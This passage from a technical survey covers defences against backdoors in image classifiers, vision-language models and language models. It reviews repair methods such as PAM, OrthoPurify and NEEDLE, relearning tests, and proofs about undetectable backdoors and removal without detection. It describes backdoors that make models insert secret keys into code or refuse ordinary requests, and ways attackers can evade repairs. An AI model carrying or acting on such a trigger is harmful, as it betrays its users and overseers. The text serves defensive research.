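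When Min and colleagues instead mixed two repaired models, one of them repaired with the real trigger, the ASR stayed low at every mixing ratio. The repaired models therefore seem to share one region of weights, while the backdoored model seems to lie in another. They conclude that most repairs leave the model just inside the safe region, where a few poisoned examples can push it out again.

However, $t$ is a fraction of each repair's total weight change, not a distance. Suppose a backdoor stops working once the weights have moved 5 units. On the way back to the original weights, the backdoor will return at $t=0.5$ if the repair moved them 10 units in total, but only at $t=0.2$ if it moved them 25 units. The curves could therefore differ because the repair with the real trigger moves the weights further or because it moves them in a better direction.

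Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), the repair by Min and colleagues that mostly passed the relearning test, deliberately moves the model away from the edge of the safe region:

1. Reconstruct a trigger from the model, insert it into clean images with their correct labels, and add ordinary clean images.
2. At each update, compute the direction from the current weights $\theta'$ back to the backdoored weights $\theta$.
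3. Take a temporary step of length $\rho$ in that direction:
$$\tilde\theta=\theta'+\rho\,\frac{\theta-\theta'}{\|\theta-\theta'\|}.$$
4. Compute the gradient of the training loss at $\tilde\theta$, where the backdoor is usually stronger.
5. Apply that gradient to $\theta'$ and discard $\tilde\theta$.

A made-up example with a single weight shows the effect. Let $k$ be the strength of the backdoor, starting at 3, and suppose the trigger changes the answer only when $k$ is above 1. With the loss $\max(0,k-1)$, ordinary training stops at $k=1$, where the trigger has only just stopped working. PAM with $\rho=0.5$ computes the slope at $k+0.5$, so it continues until $k=0.5$. With $\rho=1$, it would continue until $k=0$.

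After relearning, models repaired with PAM had an average ASR of about 1% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 4.6% for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Min and colleagues also found that a larger $\rho$ made the models more robust to relearning, though raising it above 0.3 made little further difference. This is better evidence than the curves because they changed the repair and observed the result.

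The extra movement lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%, close to the drop of about 2 points that Min and colleagues cite for PAM in general. But it fell by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100 and by 4.9 on Tiny-ImageNet, where repairing the model with the real trigger lowered it by only 2.4. Since a defender without the trigger can't measure how well a given $\rho$ works, Min and colleagues suggest choosing $\rho$ so that accuracy stays above a set minimum, such as 92%.

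A repair that matches outputs could use the same temporary step. The frozen copy contains the backdoored weights, so it could supply both the correct outputs and the direction of the step. Neither Elijah nor UNMASK does this, but it would be worth testing.

### Sharp and flat minima

Another group of repairs is based on how quickly the loss rises as the weights change. A minimum is sharp if a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot, and flat if it does not. In *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023) found sharper minima in backdoored classifiers than in clean ones, measured by the largest curvature of the loss on clean data. They suggest this is because a backdoored model has to fit two kinds of data at once.

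The repair method NGF trains only the last layer, using the natural gradient, which accounts for how strongly each weight affects the model's output probabilities. In tests with four attacks and 1% of the clean training data, ordinary gradient descent on the last layer left attack success rates of 94% to 98% and a maximum curvature in the hundreds. NGF reduced the attack success rates to between 0.4% and 2.6% and the maximum curvature to below 3. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points.

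Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network also brought the ASR below 5% in these tests, but it lowered accuracy by about 6 points. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model with the Blended backdoor, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, but the backdoor survived almost intact. The training schedule may explain the difference, since Karim and colleagues trained for 100 epochs at a fairly high learning rate. Ordinary fine-tuning can apparently remove a backdoor if it is aggressive enough to reduce the model's accuracy as well.

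An attacker can also train a backdoor into a flat minimum. Wei and colleagues tested FT-SAM, which searches for flat minima during fine-tuning, on such models. In the flattest ones, the attack success rate after FT-SAM was 55% for BadNets and 92% for Blended, compared with 1% and 3% after D3. A repair should therefore not depend on sharpness, although it may be common in backdoored models.

### Distance or direction

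TICU, a method by Chapagain and colleagues for repairing text classifiers, penalizes distance from the backdoored weights. It removed less of the backdoor when they dropped this penalty, which complicates the argument for moving far from those weights.

Wei and colleagues also measured the ASR right after the repair, and in their tests greater distance lowered it. Different tests therefore don't seem to fully explain why the two results differ, although a penalty might lower the ASR right after a repair and still make the backdoor easier to relearn.

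A shortage of data is another possible explanation, because a model whose weights change a lot can overfit a small dataset. But when Wei and colleagues gave D3 less clean data, accuracy fell and the ASR stayed low. A shortage of data could explain the TICU result only if the model without the penalty also learned to predict the target class for many clean texts. Whether it did is unknown because the clean accuracies are missing.

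Distance more likely plays a different role in the two methods. D3 trains only on clean images, so the push away from the old weights is the only part of its objective aimed at the backdoor. TICU has matching terms that reduce the trigger's effect, and its penalty may mainly limit changes that don't help remove the backdoor.

NGF shows that a distance penalty and effective removal are compatible. It adds to the ordinary training loss

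$$\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta'_i-\theta_i)^2 ,$$

where $\theta_i$ is a weight in the last layer, $F_i$ measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to it, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight with a small $F_i$ can move a long way at almost no cost, while one that matters for the model's predictions has to stay close to its old value.

### Removing the directions that carry the backdoor

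*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares distance and direction most directly. A vision-language model describes pictures or answers questions about them. It usually consists of an image encoder, a language model and a small adapter that connects the two. The paper's repair method, OrthoPurify, assumes that the attacker trained only the adapter and that the defender has trustworthy original weights $W_{\text{pre}}$, for instance from the model's publisher.

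The attacker's training changed each weight matrix by $\Delta W=W_{\text{bd}}-W_{\text{pre}}$. OrthoPurify finds the ten input directions to which this change responds most strongly. It then trains the original adapter for eight steps on 64 clean examples and finds the ten main directions of that change as well. In a test of six attacks, most of the main directions in the two changes were within 30° of each other, but one was more than 70° away. OrthoPurify treats every direction more than 50° away as part of the backdoor and removes it:

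$$W_{\text{pur}}=W_{\text{bd}}-\Delta W\,D D^{\top}.$$

The columns of $D$ are the suspicious directions, which are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. Multiplying both sides by $D$ gives $W_{\text{pur}}D=W_{\text{pre}}D$, so the repaired matrix maps these directions to the same outputs as the original matrix did.

OrthoPurify reduced the attack success rate to zero in all 24 combinations of two models, two tasks and six attacks. Each test used 512 images, so the true rates could still be as high as 0.6%. The tests also counted only replies containing the attacker's exact phrase, so they would miss a shifted trigger. OrthoPurify mostly preserved performance on clean inputs, but in one case the question-answering score fell from 70% to 61%.

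To check whether the choice of directions mattered, Yang and colleagues also removed the same number of directions closest to clean training. For the BadNets attack, removing three suspicious directions took out 3.4% of the squared length of $\Delta W$ and brought the ASR to zero. Removing the three directions closest to clean training took out 15.4% and left the ASR at 84%. Distance is proportional to the square root of these shares, so the unsuccessful edit moved the weights about twice as far.

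The same happened with two other attacks, where removing ordinary directions left ASRs of 72% and 93%. With the remaining three, removing ordinary directions lowered the ASR to 4.5% or less, but made the captions worse than removing the suspicious directions did. Overall, these results support the view that the direction in which the weights move matters more than how far they move, but they don't prove that direction also explains the TICU result, since the models and attacks were different.

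In the same paper, Yang and colleagues tested how easily the backdoor returns by training repaired models on 10 to 500 poisoned samples, using two of the attacks. Unrepaired models and models repaired by two pruning methods reached a high ASR with as few as 50 samples. The ASR rose much more slowly in models repaired with OrthoPurify.

One of those pruning methods, Fine-Pruning, had already reduced the ASR for BadNets to 0.6%, but it left at least 93% of the squared length of the change in the suspicious directions. This may explain why the backdoor returned quickly. However, the relearning test did not include a never-poisoned model, so it shows that OrthoPurify does better than pruning but not how close it comes to a clean model.

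An attacker who knows about OrthoPurify can train the backdoor to stay close to the directions of clean training. Yang and colleagues still removed such a backdoor, but they had to lower the threshold from 50° to 20°. They recommend the lowest threshold that preserves clean performance, because a defender does not know whether the attacker has trained the backdoor this way.

The need for trusted original weights also limits when OrthoPurify is worth using. A defender with enough clean data could discard the attacker's adapter and retrain the original one. OrthoPurify is most useful to someone who has only a few dozen clean examples and wants to keep what the suspect adapter has learned.

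### Editing a language model without weakening its refusals

Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, applies a similar idea to language models with a known trigger. It changes what a layer can output, whereas OrthoPurify changes how a layer responds to certain inputs. At each edited layer, NEEDLE averages the hidden vectors separately over replies to triggered prompts and replies to ordinary prompts. It then takes the difference between the two averages, removes the part that points along the ordinary average, and scales the rest to length 1 to get the backdoor direction $b$.

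Removing this direction alone can make the model less safe. Kim and colleagues found that it overlaps substantially with the directions involved in refusing harmful requests. They therefore also compared refused and compliant replies to harmful prompts, and derived four perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix $R$. Most of the overlap lies outside the main refusal direction, so protecting only that direction is not enough.

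For a matrix $W$ whose output the layer adds to the hidden vector, the edit is

$$W^{(1)}=W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\|u\|^2},\qquad u=(I-RR^{\top})\,b .$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $u$ is the part of $b$ orthogonal to the refusal directions. Because $b^{\top}u=\|u\|^2$, multiplying the edited matrix by $b^{\top}$ gives zero, so the matrix no longer produces output along the backdoor direction. Because $R^{\top}u=0$, its output along the four refusal directions stays the same. This is the smallest change to the matrix that satisfies both conditions.

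The edit grows as $b$ overlaps more with the refusal directions. Its size is $\|b^{\top}W\|/\|u\|$, compared with $\|b^{\top}W\|$ if the defender ignores refusal. The edit is 1.4 times as large if half of the squared length of $b$ lies within the refusal directions, and ten times as large if 99% does.

An edit to one layer changes what later layers receive. NEEDLE therefore works through layers 12 to 34 in order, recalculates the hidden vectors after each edit, and makes a small further correction to keep the refusal directions stable. Editing all 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B lowered the ASR in one test from 3% to zero, but increased the loss on ability tests from 0.2% to 4%.

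The table compares NEEDLE with the repairs that use fine-tuning. Results are averaged over six backdoors per model, and KL divergence is measured on clean prompts, in nats per token.

| Repair | ASR, Gemma-3-4B | KL, Gemma-3-4B | ASR, Qwen3-4B | KL, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 0.03 | 5.0% | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuning on clean prompts | 69.3% | 0.54 | 65.4% | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuning on triggered prompts with normal answers | 29.4% | 0.50 | 29.6% | 0.55 |
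| CROW | 5.0% | 0.64 | 63.3% | 0.38 |
| BD-VAX | 37.6% | 0.73 | 27.8% | 0.69 |

Part of NEEDLE's advantage may come from the choice of prompts. The backdoors that insert a secret key into code activate only when a prompt contains the trigger and asks for code. Kim and colleagues estimated NEEDLE's direction for these backdoors from coding prompts, but fine-tuned the models on general instructions with the trigger inserted. Few of those instructions would have activated the backdoors, which probably explains why fine-tuning left them largely intact. A matching loss has the same weakness, because it can correct a difference in outputs only if the repair data produce that difference.

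Fine-tuning on triggered prompts worked better than NEEDLE on backdoors that make the model refuse ordinary requests. It reduced the ASR to 0.5% on both models, while NEEDLE left up to 6.5% on Gemma and 15.5% on Qwen. The attacker's target behavior here is refusal, so the direction NEEDLE is meant to remove overlaps with the ones it has to protect.

Kim and colleagues tested the refusal constraint on a version of Gemma with a backdoor that makes it insult the user. The repair raised the share of harmful prompts that received a harmful answer by 14.0 percentage points without the constraint, by 11.6 with one protected direction, and by 5.8 with all four directions and the full method. The KL divergence on clean prompts was between 0.04 and 0.05 in all three cases, so it did not reflect the loss of safety. A defender who repairs a language model should therefore test its answers to harmful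 requests separately.

Kim and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor removed by NEEDLE is easy to relearn, and leave this to future work. The edit stops the chosen layers from producing output along $b$, but earlier layers may still recognise the trigger, and later training can undo the edit.

### What each method requires

| Method | Trigger | Data and weights | Computation | Measured cost |
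|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | Not needed | About 2,500 clean labelled images | Slightly more than ordinary fine-tuning | One class in 100 lost about 25 points |
| PAM | Reconstructed from the model | Clean labelled images | A trigger search, then fine-tuning | 2 to 5 points of accuracy |
| NGF | Not needed | About 500 clean labelled images | Training of one layer | 3.6 points of accuracy on average |
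| OrthoPurify | Not needed | 64 clean examples and trusted original weights | 46 seconds on one graphics card | Up to 9 points on one task |
| NEEDLE | Exact trigger | Triggered, ordinary and harmful prompts with replies | Measurements and edits layer by layer, without fine-tuning | More harmful answers in some models |

For an image classifier, a defender can also estimate the backdoor's direction without a trigger or the original weights. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, look for the smallest shift $s_k$ that moves all clean images into class $k$ when added to the vectors just before the last layer:

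$$\min_{s_k}\ \tfrac12\|s_k\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^{\top}(h_i+s_k)\ge0\ \text{ for all images } i \text{ and classes } j\neq k .$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector for image $i$, and $w_k$ holds the last layer's weights for class $k$. A class that needs an unusually small shift is probably the attacker's target. Iwahana and colleagues then fine-tune the model to give correct answers even with that shift added. Finding the shift takes much less compute than searching for a trigger in the pixels, because the optimisation involves only the last layer. Like D3 and FST, though, this method may leave earlier layers responding to the trigger, so the repaired model still needs a relearning test.

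## What can be proved about complete removal

Tests can show that a backdoor survived a repair, but they cannot rule out a trigger that nobody tried. A proof could, because it can cover every input of a certain kind. All existing proofs rest on assumptions about the trigger, the attacker or the task, and few of these assumptions hold for the networks that people repair in practice.

### What a small matching loss guarantees

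The limit on probability changes used in earlier sections, $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$ for a divergence of $\epsilon$, comes from Pinsker's inequality. For a divergence of 0.02, the limit is 10 percentage points. This is nearly exact when two answers are equally likely, since moving from 50–50 to 60–40 gives a divergence of 0.0204. The largest possible change is smaller when one answer is already very likely. For example, if the clean input gets its answer with 99% probability, a divergence of 0.02 lets that probability fall only to about 95.6%.

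If the top answer for a given input leads every other answer by more than 20 points, the trigger cannot change it, because the trigger can lower the top answer's score by at most 10 points and raise another answer's score by at most 10.

A matching loss, however, is an average over many inputs, so a loss of 0.02 still allows one input in ten to have a divergence of 0.2, which raises the limit for that input to 32 points. The backdoor could even work perfectly on a few inputs, and an attacker who can choose the input would look for those. Reversing a two-way answer from 99% to 1% gives a divergence of about 4.5, so an average of 0.02 allows one such reversal in every 225 inputs.

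Long answers weaken the guarantee further, because the divergence between two distributions of complete answers is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. Over 100 tokens, an average of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 2 nats, and Pinsker's limit becomes 100 points, which rules nothing out. A backdoor can act at a single token, like the malicious line of code described earlier. If all 2 nats fall at one token, the trigger can change an otherwise certain answer 86% of the time. Keeping the limit at 10 points for the whole 100-token answer would require an average of 0.0002 nats per token.

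The guarantee also covers only the triggers that the defender used. Chapagain and colleagues, who use Pinsker's inequality to justify TICU, warn that their argument does not formally guarantee deletion, because training lowers the divergence only for the available triggers. The inequality does not involve the weights either, so a model could satisfy it for every trigger and still relearn the backdoor faster than a clean model would.

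### Bounds for worst-case training

Training against the worst change to an image could, in principle, cover every trigger up to a certain size. Wei and colleagues, who developed shared adversarial unlearning, assume that inserting the trigger changes each clean image by no more than the limit used in training. The trigger is then one of the changes that the worst-case search considers, so the worst change must do at least as much damage as the trigger. They write this as

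$$R_{\text{bd}}\le R_{\text{sub}}\le R_{\text{adv}} .$$

Here $R_{\text{bd}}$ is the attack success rate (ASR), and $R_{\text{adv}}$ is the share of images that the model misclassifies under some permitted change. The middle quantity, $R_{\text{sub}}$, is smaller than $R_{\text{adv}}$ because it counts only errors that the frozen copy also makes for images on which the original backdoor worked. All three are measured on the defender's clean images from outside the target class, so the bound does not extend to new images.

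Computing $R_{\text{sub}}$ exactly would require finding the worst change for every image. Wei and colleagues approximate it with five gradient steps. If these steps miss a harmful change, the measured risk is too low and no longer bounds the ASR.

Real triggers can also exceed the assumed size limit. Wei and colleagues let each colour value change by at most 0.2. WaNet, which warps images slightly, has an average maximum change of 0.172 on CIFAR-10 but 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet. The repair worked on CIFAR-10 but failed on Tiny ImageNet.

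The white square of the BadNets attack should exceed the limit too, since turning a dark pixel white changes its values by nearly 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the repair reduced the ASR of BadNets to 1.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet, which the proof cannot explain. Perhaps smaller changes activate some of the same features as the square, so training against them also weakens the model's response to the square.

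For I-BAU, Zeng and colleagues do prove a bound for new images. They assume that the attacker adds one pattern $\delta$, of length at most $C$, to every image. For a linear classifier and $n$ clean images, the following holds with probability at least $1-\xi$:

$$\Pr[\text{error on }x+\delta]\le \hat R_\gamma+\frac{2C_\theta(\chi+C)}{\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\xi)}{2n}} .$$

The first term, $\hat R_\gamma$, is the share of the defender's images that the classifier gets wrong, or right by less than a margin $\gamma$, when they contain the pattern. $C_\theta$ and $\chi$ limit the size of the weights and of the images. At 95% confidence, the last term alone is 5 percentage points with 5,000 images and 37 points with 100. In one experiment with 100 images, the ASR was 4% after the repair, so the method can do much better than its guarantee.

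For deep networks, Zeng and colleagues prove a similar bound that includes the product of the factors by which each layer can stretch its input. With 5,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, the bound's main term is about 24 even if the margin and all weight-dependent factors are set to 1. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound places no limit on the error of image classifiers of ordinary size. Their proof that the gradient estimates converge requires the loss to be strongly convex in the trigger, which is not generally true of deep networks.

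The theory is more useful for comparing defences. For linear models, a known bound for attacks that change each image separately contains an extra factor of $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of values in an image. This factor is about 55 for an image with 3,072 values. Resistance to one shared pattern should therefore carry over to new images more easily than resistance to separate changes.

Zeng and colleagues set the maximum length to 10 in their experiments. If colour values run from 0 to 1, this is enough to turn 33 black pixels white, so the limit allows a small sticker. But the theorem requires the same numerical change in every picture, and a sticker's change varies because it replaces the pixels beneath it. Wei and colleagues point out that I-BAU has no guarantee for triggers that vary between images or are not added to them. They also found that it left the attack success rate of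 BadNets at 98% on Tiny ImageNet. Neither theory covers words inserted into a text.

### Backdoors that no test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) study attackers who control the whole training process, not just the data. These attackers hold a secret key that lets them change the classification of any input by altering it slightly. The researchers call the backdoor undetectable if no algorithm with a feasible running time can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

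The first construction can hide a backdoor in any classifier, provided the tester can only send it inputs and see the outputs. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so finding such an input without the key would mean forging a signature. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

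No number of queries can therefore certify that a classifier from an untrusted source is free of backdoors. A search for triggers would find nothing, even if it used the weights. Someone inspecting the weights might recognise the part of the network that checks signatures, because the construction does not hide it, but still could not produce a trigger. Trying to repair the classifier by matching outputs would also change nothing, because its outputs would already agree on every pair of inputs the defender could construct.

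Even with real triggered inputs, a defender might not be able to remove a backdoor by fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be converted into a slightly larger one that computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss, so fine-tuning has no effect. The defender would probably notice this and become suspicious, and could still try a method that doesn't use gradients.

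The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Detecting the tampering would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. But the proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer of random features, and Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They leave open whether such a backdoor could survive gradient descent, which most networks in use undergo. The trigger is also the same for every input, so a defender who obtains one triggered input and its clean version can work out the trigger.

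These proofs rule out any weight-inspection method that can certify every kind of network, whatever the training algorithm, but they don't rule out one for deep networks specifically.

Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a defence that averages a classifier's outputs over random noise added to the input. No matter who built the classifier, the averaged output cannot change much when the input changes by less than the size of the noise. But adding more noise lowers accuracy, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger.

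### What poisoned labels alone can hide

Attackers who can only poison the training data have much less freedom. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender can feasibly reconstruct any trigger rule that these attackers can feasibly install.

Let $V(x)$ be 1 if the input $x$ contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains a model on $m$ examples whose labels depend on $V$. If the attack succeeds, we can compute $V(x)$ almost without error by checking whether the model gives the target output on $x$. The attacker's training procedure therefore learns $V$, and a defender with $m$ labelled examples of the same kind can use it too. If $V$ is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training fails.

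A secret key does not help the attacker. If the key is part of the input, the defender can read it. If it is hidden in the weights, it could only have got there through the labels, so the same argument applies.

Kaneko tested the theory on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. Both stayed at chance when the rule was as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem. Backdoors based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics showed the same link between the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction.

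This is the most realistic of the theories, but it covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor. It also requires the defender to have as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including triggered ones, and someone who has just downloaded a model has no triggered examples. In one set of experiments, labels from an existing trigger-inversion method were an adequate substitute when the rules were simple, but the defender needed more examples as the rules became more complex. The proof also does not cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the randomness or design the poisoned inputs around a key.

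For a model that an honest developer trained on poisoned web text, obtaining triggered inputs may be a bigger obstacle to repair than cryptography.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If queries cannot reveal a backdoor, a copy trained on the model's answers to queries will not inherit it. Suppose a defender trains a new network, starting from random weights, to reproduce a suspect classifier's answers. If nobody without the key can find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original classifier, which had no backdoor added, then both will almost certainly give the same answers on the defender's inputs. The defender then gets the same copy as they would by training on the original's answers.

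This follows from the definition of the signature backdoor, but the repair takes a lot of compute because it requires training a new network. The argument fails if training starts from the suspect weights, as it does in Elijah, UNMASK and TICU. It also fails for cruder backdoors, whose wrong answers may appear in response to the defender's queries.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) develop a general theory of removing backdoors without detecting them. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

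The simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, a user picks a random number $u$, has the program compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then has it add the two results. The chance that at least one of the three additions is wrong is at most 45%, so the final answer is right more than half the time, and a majority vote over many repetitions makes errors rare. An attacker who planted a wrong answer for one particular pair would gain almost nothing, because the program would hardly ever receive that pair.

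For machine-learning models, Goldwasser and colleagues require the repaired model to be essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor. It should look like a sample from a distribution of clean models that the defender has chosen, such as those that honest training would produce. This is close to comparing the repaired model with a retrained one, except that the similarity is proved rather than tested. The defender needs only query access to the suspect model and assumes nothing about how it works inside. The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check on a random sample.

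This requires an assumption about the task. In one of their results, the inputs are strings of $+1$s and $-1$s, drawn uniformly at random. Any function of such strings is a weighted sum of products of their entries. Suppose that every non-zero weight in the true function is at least $\tau$ in size, as in a shallow decision tree. The squared differences between the model's weights and the true ones add up to the model's mean squared distance from the true function. If that distance is below $\tau^2/4$, each weight differs from its true value by less than $\tau/2$. The model's weights are therefore larger than $\tau/2$ in size for products with non-zero weight in the true function, and smaller than $\tau/2$ for all others.

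A known algorithm can find the important products by querying the model. The defender then discards the model and estimates the weights from trustworthy labelled examples. The attacker has no influence on the result. Because the result uses none of the suspect model's parameters, it also doesn't make the backdoor easier to relearn.

Another result covers tasks in which the correct answer is a linear function of $n$ numbers. To get the answer for a suspicious input, the defender picks two random points on a line through it, runs the model on both, and uses the two outputs to calculate the value at the input. The defender repeats this and takes the median. Each point must be uniformly distributed over all permitted inputs, so an attacker cannot steer the queries towards corrupted regions. Averaging the model's outputs on noisy copies of the input lacks this protection, because an attacker can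 corrupt all the answers around a chosen input.

The method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not grow with $n$. But extending the line magnifies errors. To guarantee a final error of at most $\delta$, the model's error on most inputs must be at most $\delta/(20n)$. For an input with $n = 3{,}072$ numbers, that is about 61,000 times smaller than $\delta$. An improved version tolerates errors of about $\delta/n^{1/10}$ if the noise in the true labels is harmless. For polynomials of degree $d$, the magnification is on the order of $(nd^2)^d$, which is about 150 million for degree 2 and the same $n$, ignoring constants.

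What can be proved also depends on who chooses the task. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that nature chooses the task and the attacker chooses the input. They contrast this with the work of Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, in which the attacker chooses the task and the input is random. According to Kaneko, the work of Christiano and colleagues includes backdoors that cannot be defended against.

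The proofs that a backdoor can be removed without first being detected don't cover modern image classifiers or language models. The method for linear functions works because the answers at two random points determine the answer at a third. Image classification has no obvious equivalent, since the correct labels of random pictures don't seem to determine whether another photograph shows a stop sign. Goldwasser and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.
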